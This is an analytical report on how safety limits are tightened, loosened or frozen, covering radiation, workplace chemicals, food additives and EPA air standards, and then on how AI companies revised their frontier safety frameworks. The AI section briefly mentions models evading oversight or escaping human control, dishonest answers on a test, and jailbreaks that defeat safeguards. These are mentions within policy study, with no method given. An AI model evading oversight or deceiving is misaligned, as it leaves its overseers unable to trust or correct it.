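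The sorbitan esters case will show how JECFA's approach works for additives that companies already use widely. Because the temporary limit is the same as the old one, a reassuring study would not allow manufacturers to use more. Manufacturers' main reason to meet the 2027 deadline is the risk that JECFA will withdraw the ADI, though JECFA can also extend the deadline.

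## What decided whether a limit was tightened, loosened or left alone?

How a regulator chose its first limit helps to predict whether the limit later tightened or loosened, but the procedure for revising it better predicts whether it changed at all. The table compares twelve of the cases from the four fields. They cover a range of outcomes, so counting the rows would not show how often limits tighten in general.

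| Case | How the first limit was chosen | Change | Source of new evidence | Cost of complying at the time | Who could revise it | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation, workers (ICRP) | A tenth of what X-ray staff seemed to tolerate | 500 to 20 mSv a year | Bomb survivors | Low for most employers | ICRP, as advice | Old limit stayed |
| Radiation, US workers (NRC) | Earlier expert advice | Kept at 50 mSv | The same | Low for most, but disputed | NRC | Old limit stayed |
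| Benzene at work (ACGIH) | Compiled from older lists | 100 to 0.02 ppm | Exposed workers | None required, as the list is advisory | ACGIH committee and board | Old limit stayed |
| Vinyl chloride at work (OSHA) | Copied from ACGIH | 500 to 1 ppm | Cancers in workers and animals | Feared high, proved manageable | OSHA | Old limit stayed |
| 212 workplace limits (OSHA) | Mostly copied from ACGIH | Lowered in 1989, restored in 1993 | None for the reversal | Disputed by some industries | OSHA, subject to the courts | Old limits stayed |
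| Aluminium in food (JECFA) | Animal studies | 7 to 1 to 2 mg/kg a week | Better rat study | No stated role | JECFA | Old limit stayed |
| Arsenic in water (WHO) | Provisional value set by what was practical | 200 to 50 to 10 micrograms per litre, then frozen | Exposed people | High below 10 | WHO, as advice | Old value stayed |
| PFOA in water (EPA) | Short-term effects in mice | 400 to 4 parts per trillion | Exposed people | High | EPA, but it may not weaken protection | No binding limit until 2024 |
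| Sucralose (JECFA) | Temporary ADI | 3.5 to 15 mg/kg a day | Manufacturer | A strict limit restricted sales | JECFA | JECFA could withdraw the ADI |
| Erythrosine (JECFA) | Full ADI | 2.5 to 0.05 to 0.1 mg/kg a day | Rat studies, some from manufacturers | No stated role | JECFA | JECFA could withdraw the temporary ADI |
| Brominated vegetable oil (FDA) | A tenth of existing use | 15 ppm for 54 years, then a ban | Government rat study | Low by 2024 | FDA | Sales continued |
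| 84 food colours (FDA) | Permission to continue existing use | 20 approved and 12 found unsafe by 1977 | Mostly manufacturers | High for food companies | FDA | Permission expired unless the FDA extended it |

### Does an extra margin predict loosening?

If a regulator lowers a limit by an extra factor because a study is missing, it should be able to raise the limit when a reassuring study arrives. Four temporary limits rose when regulators replaced them with full ones. Sucralose's rose about fourfold, rosemary extract's and erythrosine's doubled, and bisphenol A's rose fivefold in 2006. Aluminium's weekly limit rose for the same reason.

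Temporary limits also fell, slightly less often than they rose but by more overall. JECFA cut erythrosine's from 1.25 mg/kg to 0.05 mg/kg in two steps before doubling it, and EFSA cut its 2015 limit for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000. Multiplied together, the four rises come to a factor of about 86 and the three falls to 500,000. If the German agency's much higher limit for bisphenol A is used instead of EFSA's, the falls still come to a factor of 500.

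The reason for the extra factor may explain the difference. For sucralose and rosemary extract, JECFA was mainly waiting for missing data. For erythrosine, it had already seen thyroid tumours in rats, and for bisphenol A, EFSA was worried about effects on several organs. Limits may therefore be more likely to loosen when the extra factor covers a missing test than when it follows a warning of harm. This explanation is based on only a handful of results and was formed after they were known. The sorbitan esters will be a small test of it, because JECFA made their limit temporary after a warning about chromosome damage.

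A large safety margin also cannot make up for starting from too high a dose. EPA used a safety factor of 2,430 for its first PFOA advisory, but its binding limit is a hundred times lower than that advisory, partly because studies of people had found effects at much lower doses.

### Do limits that industry can already meet get stricter?

ACGIH's long run of cuts fits this prediction if, as Roach and Rappaport concluded, its limits started near what factories already achieved.

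But OSHA started from nearly the same list, with the same science available, and changed very little, probably because its procedures made limits much harder to revise. Employers also had more reason to resist OSHA, because they had to obey its limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of procedure.

A limit based on what is practical can be tightened when practice improves, but only if someone reopens it. OSHA's feasibility-based limits have not kept up with improvements in technology, and its benzene limit has not changed since 1987. WHO's value for arsenic in water has not changed since 1993, although some places now use a lower one.

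Standard-setting bodies sometimes raised limits that were hard to meet. WHO did this for lead in water and ACGIH for lead in air, though both later reversed the increase. OSHA kept its limit for vinyl chloride despite fears about the cost. Predictions of high cost are therefore a poor guide to whether a strict limit will last.

### Does a default that favours continued use cause freezing?

Brominated vegetable oil, whose interim approval had no end date, fits this prediction best. OSHA's workplace limits and the NRC's dose limit for workers also stayed in force unless the responsible agency carried out a difficult revision.

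However, the old limit also stays in force by default at the ICRP and ACGIH, and both revised their limits repeatedly. This default seems to freeze limits mainly when changing one takes much more effort than leaving it alone. Even then, strong evidence of harm can force a change, as the deaths of vinyl chloride workers did in 1974.

An expiry date works better when the regulator cannot extend it, as with the 1962 law on medicines. America's provisional colours were to be banned by default when their deadline passed, but the FDA repeatedly extended it, so the colours stayed on sale.

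Defaults can also undo a tightening. When a court struck down OSHA's 1989 rule, the older limits automatically returned. If the law had kept the new limits in force while OSHA corrected its reasoning, the ruling would not have loosened them.

### Lasting harm, evidence and cost

Regulators started with lax limits for PFOA and methylmercury and tightened them later, even though PFOA persists in the body and methylmercury can do permanent harm. They could not act on lasting effects that they had not yet recognised. Economic theory suggests starting with a strict limit when harm is hard to reverse, then loosening it if the hazard proves milder than feared, but the record offers little support for this pattern.

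The source of the evidence was a better guide to whether a limit rose or fell. Data from manufacturers preceded increases in the limits for sucralose and erythrosine and in several of ACGIH's limits, while research by governments and universities led to many of the cuts. This does not prove that companies biased the results, because regulators often asked manufacturers to resolve a doubt that was keeping a limit low, while outside researchers often studied people because they suspected harm. There were exceptions, such as Dow's evidence of harm from vinyl chloride and the reassuring Finnish study of uranium.

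Limits were easier to tighten when compliance cost little. Japan lowered its limits for caesium in food once little food exceeded them, and the FDA faced almost no opposition to banning brominated vegetable oil after drink makers had found substitutes. But the NRC did not lower its dose limit, even though complying with a lower one would have cost little.

### Are the famous cases typical?

Historians and campaigners have good reason to write about asbestos or benzene, where a weak limit let people die. They usually have less reason to write about a limit that proved needlessly strict, and even less to write about one that hasn't changed since 1965. A collection of well-known cases will therefore include too many limits that were tightened and probably too few that were left alone.

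Limits that are too strict are also harder to notice than limits that are too lax. A lax limit may make workers or patients ill, and someone may then investigate. When a limit is too strict, the cost is spread across many products, and researchers have little reason to study a chemical that people now rarely encounter. A regulator could treat years without injuries as mild reassurance and raise the limit, much as ACGIH did for trimethyl phosphite when Mobil found no eye damage in 179 workers. Few other increases in the four fields rested on such evidence.

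One way to avoid these problems is to examine a whole set of limits, including obscure ones. OSHA's 1989 rule lowered about half of the agency's older limits and raised one. By contrast, JECFA lowered none of the limits in its nine recent decisions on additives with numerical limits.

*Reassessment of Occupational Exposure Limits* (Stouten, Ott and colleagues, 2008) describes a Dutch project that tested older workplace limits against the scientific literature instead of another organisation's list. The Netherlands had copied most of its limits from ACGIH in the 1970s, and the government asked for a review after critics questioned them. An international committee searched the published research on each substance, chose a key study and applied uncertainty factors to its results. It completed reports on 161 substances.

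| Result | Substances |
|---|---|
| New limit lower by a factor of 2–5 | 24 |
| Lower by a factor of 6–10 | 16 |
| Lower by a factor of 11–20 | 11 |
| Lower by a factor of more than 20 | 7 |
| Within a factor of two of the old limit | 7 |
| New limit, but no old one to compare | 1 |
| Too little data to set a limit | 95 |

The committee recommended raising no limit by a factor of two or more. Of the 95 limits it could not replace, it thought 24 were probably too high and one was probably stricter than necessary.

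These results exaggerate how often old limits were too weak, because the government had sent the committee the doubtful ones. Screeners had earlier reviewed the limits for almost 300 substances and suspected that 109 were too high, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Health-based Reassessment of Administrative Occupational Exposure Limits* (2002). The screeners could not find adequate support for roughly another hundred. But even if all the other limits were sound, the 58 that the committee lowered were about a fifth of those screened.

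Much of the reduction also came from a change of method. The committee generally divided results from animals by at least nine, whereas ACGIH did not use such factors. That alone could account for most of the 40 cuts of up to tenfold. The 18 larger cuts are harder to explain this way, though the committee sometimes divided by more than nine. The Dutch study is therefore good evidence that the old limits fell short of modern standards of caution, but weaker evidence that researchers had discovered new dangers.

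A review can find that limits are too lax and still end with fewer enforceable limits. By September 2006 the Netherlands had adopted 52 of the committee's 66 limits and kept only six of the 95 that lacked enough data. It then made employers and employees responsible for setting limits for most substances, and the new list of legally binding limits included only six of the 66. Germany also removed about 420 of its roughly 710 limits in 2005, either because they were plainly not based on health or because they needed closer examination. Employers in both countries still had to keep workplaces safe, but for many substances they no longer had an official limit to meet.

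### How common are false alarms?

If regulators often restrict things that later prove harmless, a history made up mainly of dangerous substances will leave out many justified loosenings. To find such unnecessary restrictions, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions, most of them from a few books and articles by those critics.

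Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies where possible, then national reviews, then individual studies.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
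| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Cancer warnings on saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false alarms were America's 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, its decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and its reluctance to allow food irradiation. Only saccharin and irradiation are much like the limits in this history, and regulators eventually loosened the rules on both. In 1968 the US government withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after finding that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The FDA later reviewed more than 400 toxicology studies and judged only five sound enough to support safety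 on their own. In 1983 it began allowing irradiation of more foods, starting with spices.

The original study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), used the same 88 cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) argued that its classification made false alarms hard to find. He objected that it counted some risks as real because nobody had found a threshold for harm, or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure. That reasoning treats a regulator's caution as evidence that the caution was justified. He also thought the study sometimes treated a disputed statistical association as a proven cause.

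Hansen and Tickner are more confident that genuine false alarms are rare than their figures justify, though they accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Of the 32 cases they classified as either a real risk or a false alarm, four were false alarms. That total would rise to 20 if half of the uncertain cases also involved government action and later proved harmless. They also conclude that false alarms are much rarer than missed hazards, but they counted only the alleged false alarms.

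The study is more useful as a check on the critics, since most of their examples did not show what they claimed. It provides little evidence of how often limits are too strict, because Hansen and Tickner would count a substance that is dangerous at high doses as a real risk even if its limit were a hundred times lower than necessary.

### Does a scheduled review help?

Many of the frozen limits had no deadline for review, or one that the regulator could extend. By contrast, since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required EPA to complete a "thorough review" of its national standards for six common air pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. This is meant to stop the standards falling too far behind the science, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

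An independent committee of experts, CASAC, recommends changes about a year before each deadline, and EPA must explain any important difference from the committee's advice. EPA has to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety" and may not consider cost when setting the limit.

| Year | Ozone (ppm) | Fine particles, annual average (micrograms per m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.08 over one hour, for a wider group of pollutants | No standard |
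| 1979 | 0.12 over one hour, for ozone alone | No standard |
| 1993 | Kept | No standard |
| 1997 | 0.08 over eight hours | 15 |
| 2006 | No decision | Kept |
| 2008 | 0.075 | No decision |
| 2012 | No decision | 12 |
| 2015 | 0.070 | No decision |
| 2020 | Kept | Kept |
| 2024 | No decision | 9 |

In 1979, EPA raised its ozone limit by half, to 0.12 ppm, after first proposing 0.10. The agency had based the original limit largely on a study of asthma patients in Los Angeles, but now decided that the study did not show harm at such low concentrations. White House economists had also pressed for a looser limit because of the cost. The reassessment justified some loosening, but the further increase from 0.10 to 0.12 is harder to separate from the pressure over cost.

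All the later changes to these two standards tightened them. The 1997 ozone standard was stricter than the 1979 one. Its limit of 0.08 is an eight-hour average, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier one-hour limits, including the one that was also 0.08.

EPA often missed its deadlines. After its 1979 decision on ozone, it took 14 years to complete the next one, and did so only after a lawsuit. Cost could also affect when EPA acted, even though the law did not let EPA consider cost when setting the limit itself. In 2011 President Obama told EPA to drop a planned cut in the ozone standard, citing the burden of regulation during a weak economic recovery, and EPA did not lower the standard until 2015. Even so, EPA has reconsidered these standards far more often than OSHA has reconsidered most of its workplace limits. The schedule probably helped, because campaigners could sue when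 EPA missed a deadline. Air pollution has also been studied much more than most industrial chemicals.

A regulator may act on the evidence differently from one review to the next. In 2020 CASAC could not agree on whether to lower the fine-particle standard. Some members thought the link with deaths and serious illness was too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places with average pollution below 12 micrograms per cubic metre. EPA kept the standard, noting that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5.

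In 2021, after President Biden took office, EPA replaced CASAC's members. It also reopened the question and added newer studies. CASAC now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11. EPA chose 9 in 2024. The cut reflects both new research and the greater influence of people who favoured a stricter standard.

In November 2025, under President Trump, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the 2024 fine particulate standard. EPA argued that it should have completed a thorough review and considered the cost before lowering the standard. A ruling in EPA's favor would have let it avoid the public process needed to repeal the standard, according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026).

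On 26 June 2026 the court unanimously rejected both arguments. It ruled that EPA must carry out the thorough review every five years but may revise a standard sooner with a narrower review of the relevant research. It also held that the ban on considering cost applies to revising a standard as well as to setting the first one.

The standard was still 9 µg/m³ in mid-November (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026), but EPA had not yet identified the places that exceed it. Once it does, states with such places must plan how to reduce their pollution. Until then, much of the extra protection has no practical effect. In July a federal court in California ordered EPA to finish identifying the places by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). The Kentucky Attorney General has petitioned the Supreme Court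 to review the June ruling.

That ruling could make it easier to loosen the standard as well as tighten it. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that EPA can now reopen the standard without a thorough review. The Clean Air Act does not forbid EPA from raising it, though any new figure would have to protect health without regard to cost. If EPA did raise it, a 1990 amendment would require places that had not yet met the old standard to keep pollution controls at least as strict as before.

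## How have AI companies revised their safety frameworks?

AI companies have weakened existing commitments in their safety frameworks about three times as often as they have strengthened them. They have also added many new commitments. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it without anyone's approval. No regulator sets these limits the way the EPA sets air-quality standards.

The main evidence comes from Zhu's *Silent Revision*, which compares successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

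### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and each company's own account of its changes. Only seven had revised their frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. They had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced 12 of them.

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement of what the company does, will do or may do about risk. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu found the passage on the same subject in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Commitments with no earlier counterpart counted as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

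Rewording counted as a change only if it altered what the company committed to do, when, or how firmly. Replacing "will" with "aim to", or "aim to" with "may", was a weakening. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" also counted as a change, because the list defined what the commitment covered, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" did not.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
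|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 to 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

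(The strengthened column adds up to 77, one more than the study's total of 306 allows.)

Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the 12 revisions. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, Meta's 2026 revision, and an xAI revision that changed only four existing commitments. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings, but the share of weakenings is still 67% when Anthropic is excluded.

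### What the 75% leaves out

The three-quarters figure is a share of the changes, not of all commitments. Companies weakened, removed or moved 43% of the 536 commitments in the older versions, strengthened about 14% and left the rest much as they were. The total of 536 counts a commitment again each time its company revised the document.

The 75% weakened share also excludes the 173 additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. That would overstate the strengthening, because a new commitment may only be a promise to consider something. Meta made a third of the additions, and Zhu warns that Naver's are overcounted because its 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary. Still, the frameworks gained a lot of new material that the 75% does not reflect.

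Each change counts equally. Microsoft's switch from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's decision, in version 3.0 of its framework, to drop its promise to pause training whether or not its competitors did.

The coding rules bias the count slightly towards weakening. They rank a plain statement such as "we test every model" as high as "we must", so its wording can only become less firm, although its scope can still grow. They also count the 54 mixed changes as weakenings. Without those changes, the share of weakenings is 70%.

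Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules and settled disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks. Two other Claude models re-coded a sample of 50 entries and found weakening shares of 77% and 78%, compared with Zhu's 85%. The overall trend towards weakening therefore looks reliable, though the exact percentage is less certain. There is no obvious sign that the models favoured Anthropic, since 93% of the changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 of its framework count as weakenings.

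The main count excludes seven revisions, six by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind. Zhu separately examined one of these, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found four weakenings and one addition.

Zhu did not record whether new evidence about the hazard justified a change, so the study measures loosening but cannot show erosion. It also covers only the text of the frameworks, and a company can take precautions it has not promised or break promises it has made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

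### Did the companies say what they had changed?

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. For the other eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn about each change. Of 392 changes, including additions, the companies clearly identified 140, referred vaguely to 134 and left out 118.

Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting" how often it updated the framework, without mentioning that the reviews would be half as frequent.

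Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened their frameworks, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Almost all of this gap comes from changes they mentioned only vaguely. They left out 33% of weakening changes and 30% of strengthening ones altogether, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that companies describe weakening changes less clearly, though the coders agreed least on whether a reference was clear or vague. It is not reasonable evidence that companies omit weakening changes more often.

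Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 changes. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five other revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest.

Some edits did not come with a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different file also labelled version 1.1. The change narrowed the framework's coverage from new models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that would exceed them.

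### How strict were the frameworks to begin with?

Zhu measured how commitments changed but not how strong they were at the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in 2025 and updated in 2026, is a better guide to their initial strength. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

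The criteria describe an ideal that no AI company was trying to meet, so the low scores are not surprising. Companies also earn points for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI's researchers were scoring them, and both lost points on several criteria. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately about certain threats, saying instead that it "may" do so.

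These findings agree with Zhu's, but the two are not fully independent, because Zhu used some of SaferAI's examples to calibrate the coding. SaferAI also listed only changes that lowered scores. Zhu counted 17 strengthenings and 34 weakenings in the same two revisions.

### Thresholds with fewer numbers

Several companies removed numbers from the rules that decide when a model needs testing or stronger safeguards.

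| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of further improvement | A risk report every three to six months |
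| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK | Each risk must be acceptable, with a margin of security |
| Naver, July 2026 | Assessment every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assessment before launch and evaluation afterwards |

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for when its models have begun to accelerate AI research. The old version used 2020–2024 as the period for comparison and gave doubling as an example of research "substantially" accelerating, so outsiders knew roughly what the word meant. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, does not define "historical rates", so the company could compare research speed with 2020–2024 or with the previous year. Suppose research ran at a speed of 1 in 2020–2024, 1.5 the next year and 2.2 the year after. It would then be more than twice as fast as in 2020–2024,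 but only 47% faster than the year before.

Google DeepMind also made a smaller edit that may matter more. Its old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model able to double the pace of research would have met the old threshold before anyone used it, but would meet the new one only after the speed-up had happened. The company does set earlier alert thresholds to warn that a model is getting close.

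Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, but this definition is now less precise.

Removing a numerical limit does not always reduce protection. xAI's old rule allowed a model to answer dishonestly almost half the time, so removing it did little to reduce safety. Anthropic's reports may be more frequent than its old assessments. But outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a numerical limit much more easily than whether it was right to call a risk acceptable.

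### Other changes to the rules

Google DeepMind's next revision mostly tightened its framework. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds two lower "tracked" levels, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight, which the previous version discussed only as an illustration. A model that reaches this second level now needs periodic risk assessments, including of risky uses inside Google. The company also raised its recommended security for models that pass the misuse thresholds, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

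Even this revision loosened some things. Google DeepMind had promised to update the framework at least once a year and now promises only to review it. The research-speed threshold is as vague as it was in version 3.0.

OpenAI's largest change was to its rule for releasing models that pass a threshold. The company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, it said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking suitable precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below.

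OpenAI also stopped assessing political persuasion as a risk under the framework, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. It had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but the new version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI did not mention this change in its twelve-item changelog. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk.

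OpenAI's rewrite also made improvements that a count of weakened commitments would miss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, found the new version better organised and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded overall that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

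Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and recorded the change in its changelog. The old rule also required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so a model could eventually be released. The new rule requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu counts this change as a weakening, though it is one of the mixed cases in that count.

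### If a competitor goes first

Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards because of what a rival has done. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations' frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in their risk assessments.

| Company | Role of competitors' models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
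| OpenAI, 2025 | It could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It may set lower security for a model no more capable than others with weaker security |
| Meta, 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the harm would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | They compare a model with tools that are already available |

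Provisions for loosening restrictions have grown broader. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks had none. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. In version 3.0, it instead promises to delay dangerous development when it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for these clauses is strongest when the risk is deliberate misuse. If a would-be terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, another company's strict filters may stop very few attacks while hindering legitimate biologists. A careful company could also lose customers because of its strict safeguards, leaving more of the market to careless ones. OpenAI argues that its own safeguards could do less to reduce the overall risk if a rival's system were unguarded.

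Even for misuse, this assumes that attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. The company would also have to judge the rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and companies already have trouble measuring their own.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. A company with 500 million users that drops its safeguards will harm about 500 more people, whatever its rival does. If two models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

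The clauses could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to rigorously confirm the rival's release, announce any reduction in its own safeguards, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards. Google DeepMind sets no such minimum. When it decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it may consider whether similar models have few safeguards, because then "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It kept this reasoning in version 3.1 of its framework.

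Meta's 2025 definition goes further because the comparison with rivals' models is part of the threshold. Once a rival releases a model that could enable the same attack, Meta's model is no longer essential to the attack and so falls below the critical level, even if Meta doesn't revise its framework.

If a company lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses, the change would be erosion, because it would be based on new information about a competitor rather than about the hazard. Lowering them might still be sensible in some cases of misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would sound odd in aviation, where no airline could expect a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

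### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now cover revisions to safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework, and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

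As Zhu describes them, neither California's rules nor the EU's require a company to list every commitment it has changed. A company can meet the California duty with a general justification and the EU duty with a broad description. California leaves "material" undefined. A company can weaken a commitment as long as it follows the procedure and still meets any minimum requirements. These revision duties include nothing like the clause in America's drinking-water law that forbids EPA to reduce protection.

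The California law could even encourage weaker promises, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which makes specific commitments legally riskier than vague ones. Microsoft seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary commitment with a legal minimum. It said it changed its review schedule to align with regulation, and the new twelve-month interval is the longest the EU Code allows.

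Some companies have responded with separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the California and EU rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider approach. Anthropic has a similar document, whose changelog lists four versions. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the files, so outsiders could not check the changes listed in the changelog.

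There is no sign yet that the rules have made revisions clearer. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before 2026 for which they gave an account, and 67% in the five since. Before 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. There are too few revisions for either difference to mean much. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which a marked-up copy alone does not do.

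## What happens to an AI capability threshold when a model reaches it?

A capability threshold puts little burden on a company until one of its models comes close to it, as has now happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards and narrowed its security standard in the same month of 2025. It later redefined its threshold for AI research several times before declaring it met in November 2026. OpenAI did not change its highest cybersecurity threshold when its Astra model reached it. It delayed parts of Astra's development, then judged its safeguards good enough for release.

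### Stronger safeguards, narrower standard

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described the company's next set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in detail. It left later safeguards largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about the models that would need them.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly guard against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the safeguards to these models anyway and found the burden reasonable.

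On 14 May 2025 Anthropic reduced what its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard already didn't cover attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and after the change it didn't cover attacks by any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's main fear was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

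The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker, because one employee could steal a model and publish it, giving everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic cited no new evidence about insiders, so this looks like a small case of erosion.

The table classifies the main changes to Anthropic's policy that bear on its thresholds.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New AI research threshold; an older threshold for autonomy now triggers only further tests | Unclear |
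| March 2025 | AI research threshold split into two levels | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Loosening |
| February 2026 | Promise to hold back without adequate safeguards now depends on competitors | Loosening |
| February 2026 | Lower AI research threshold dropped | Loosening |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tightening |
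| April 2026 | Doubling refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Unclear |
| April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand outside review | Tightening |
| May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons rewritten | Unclear |
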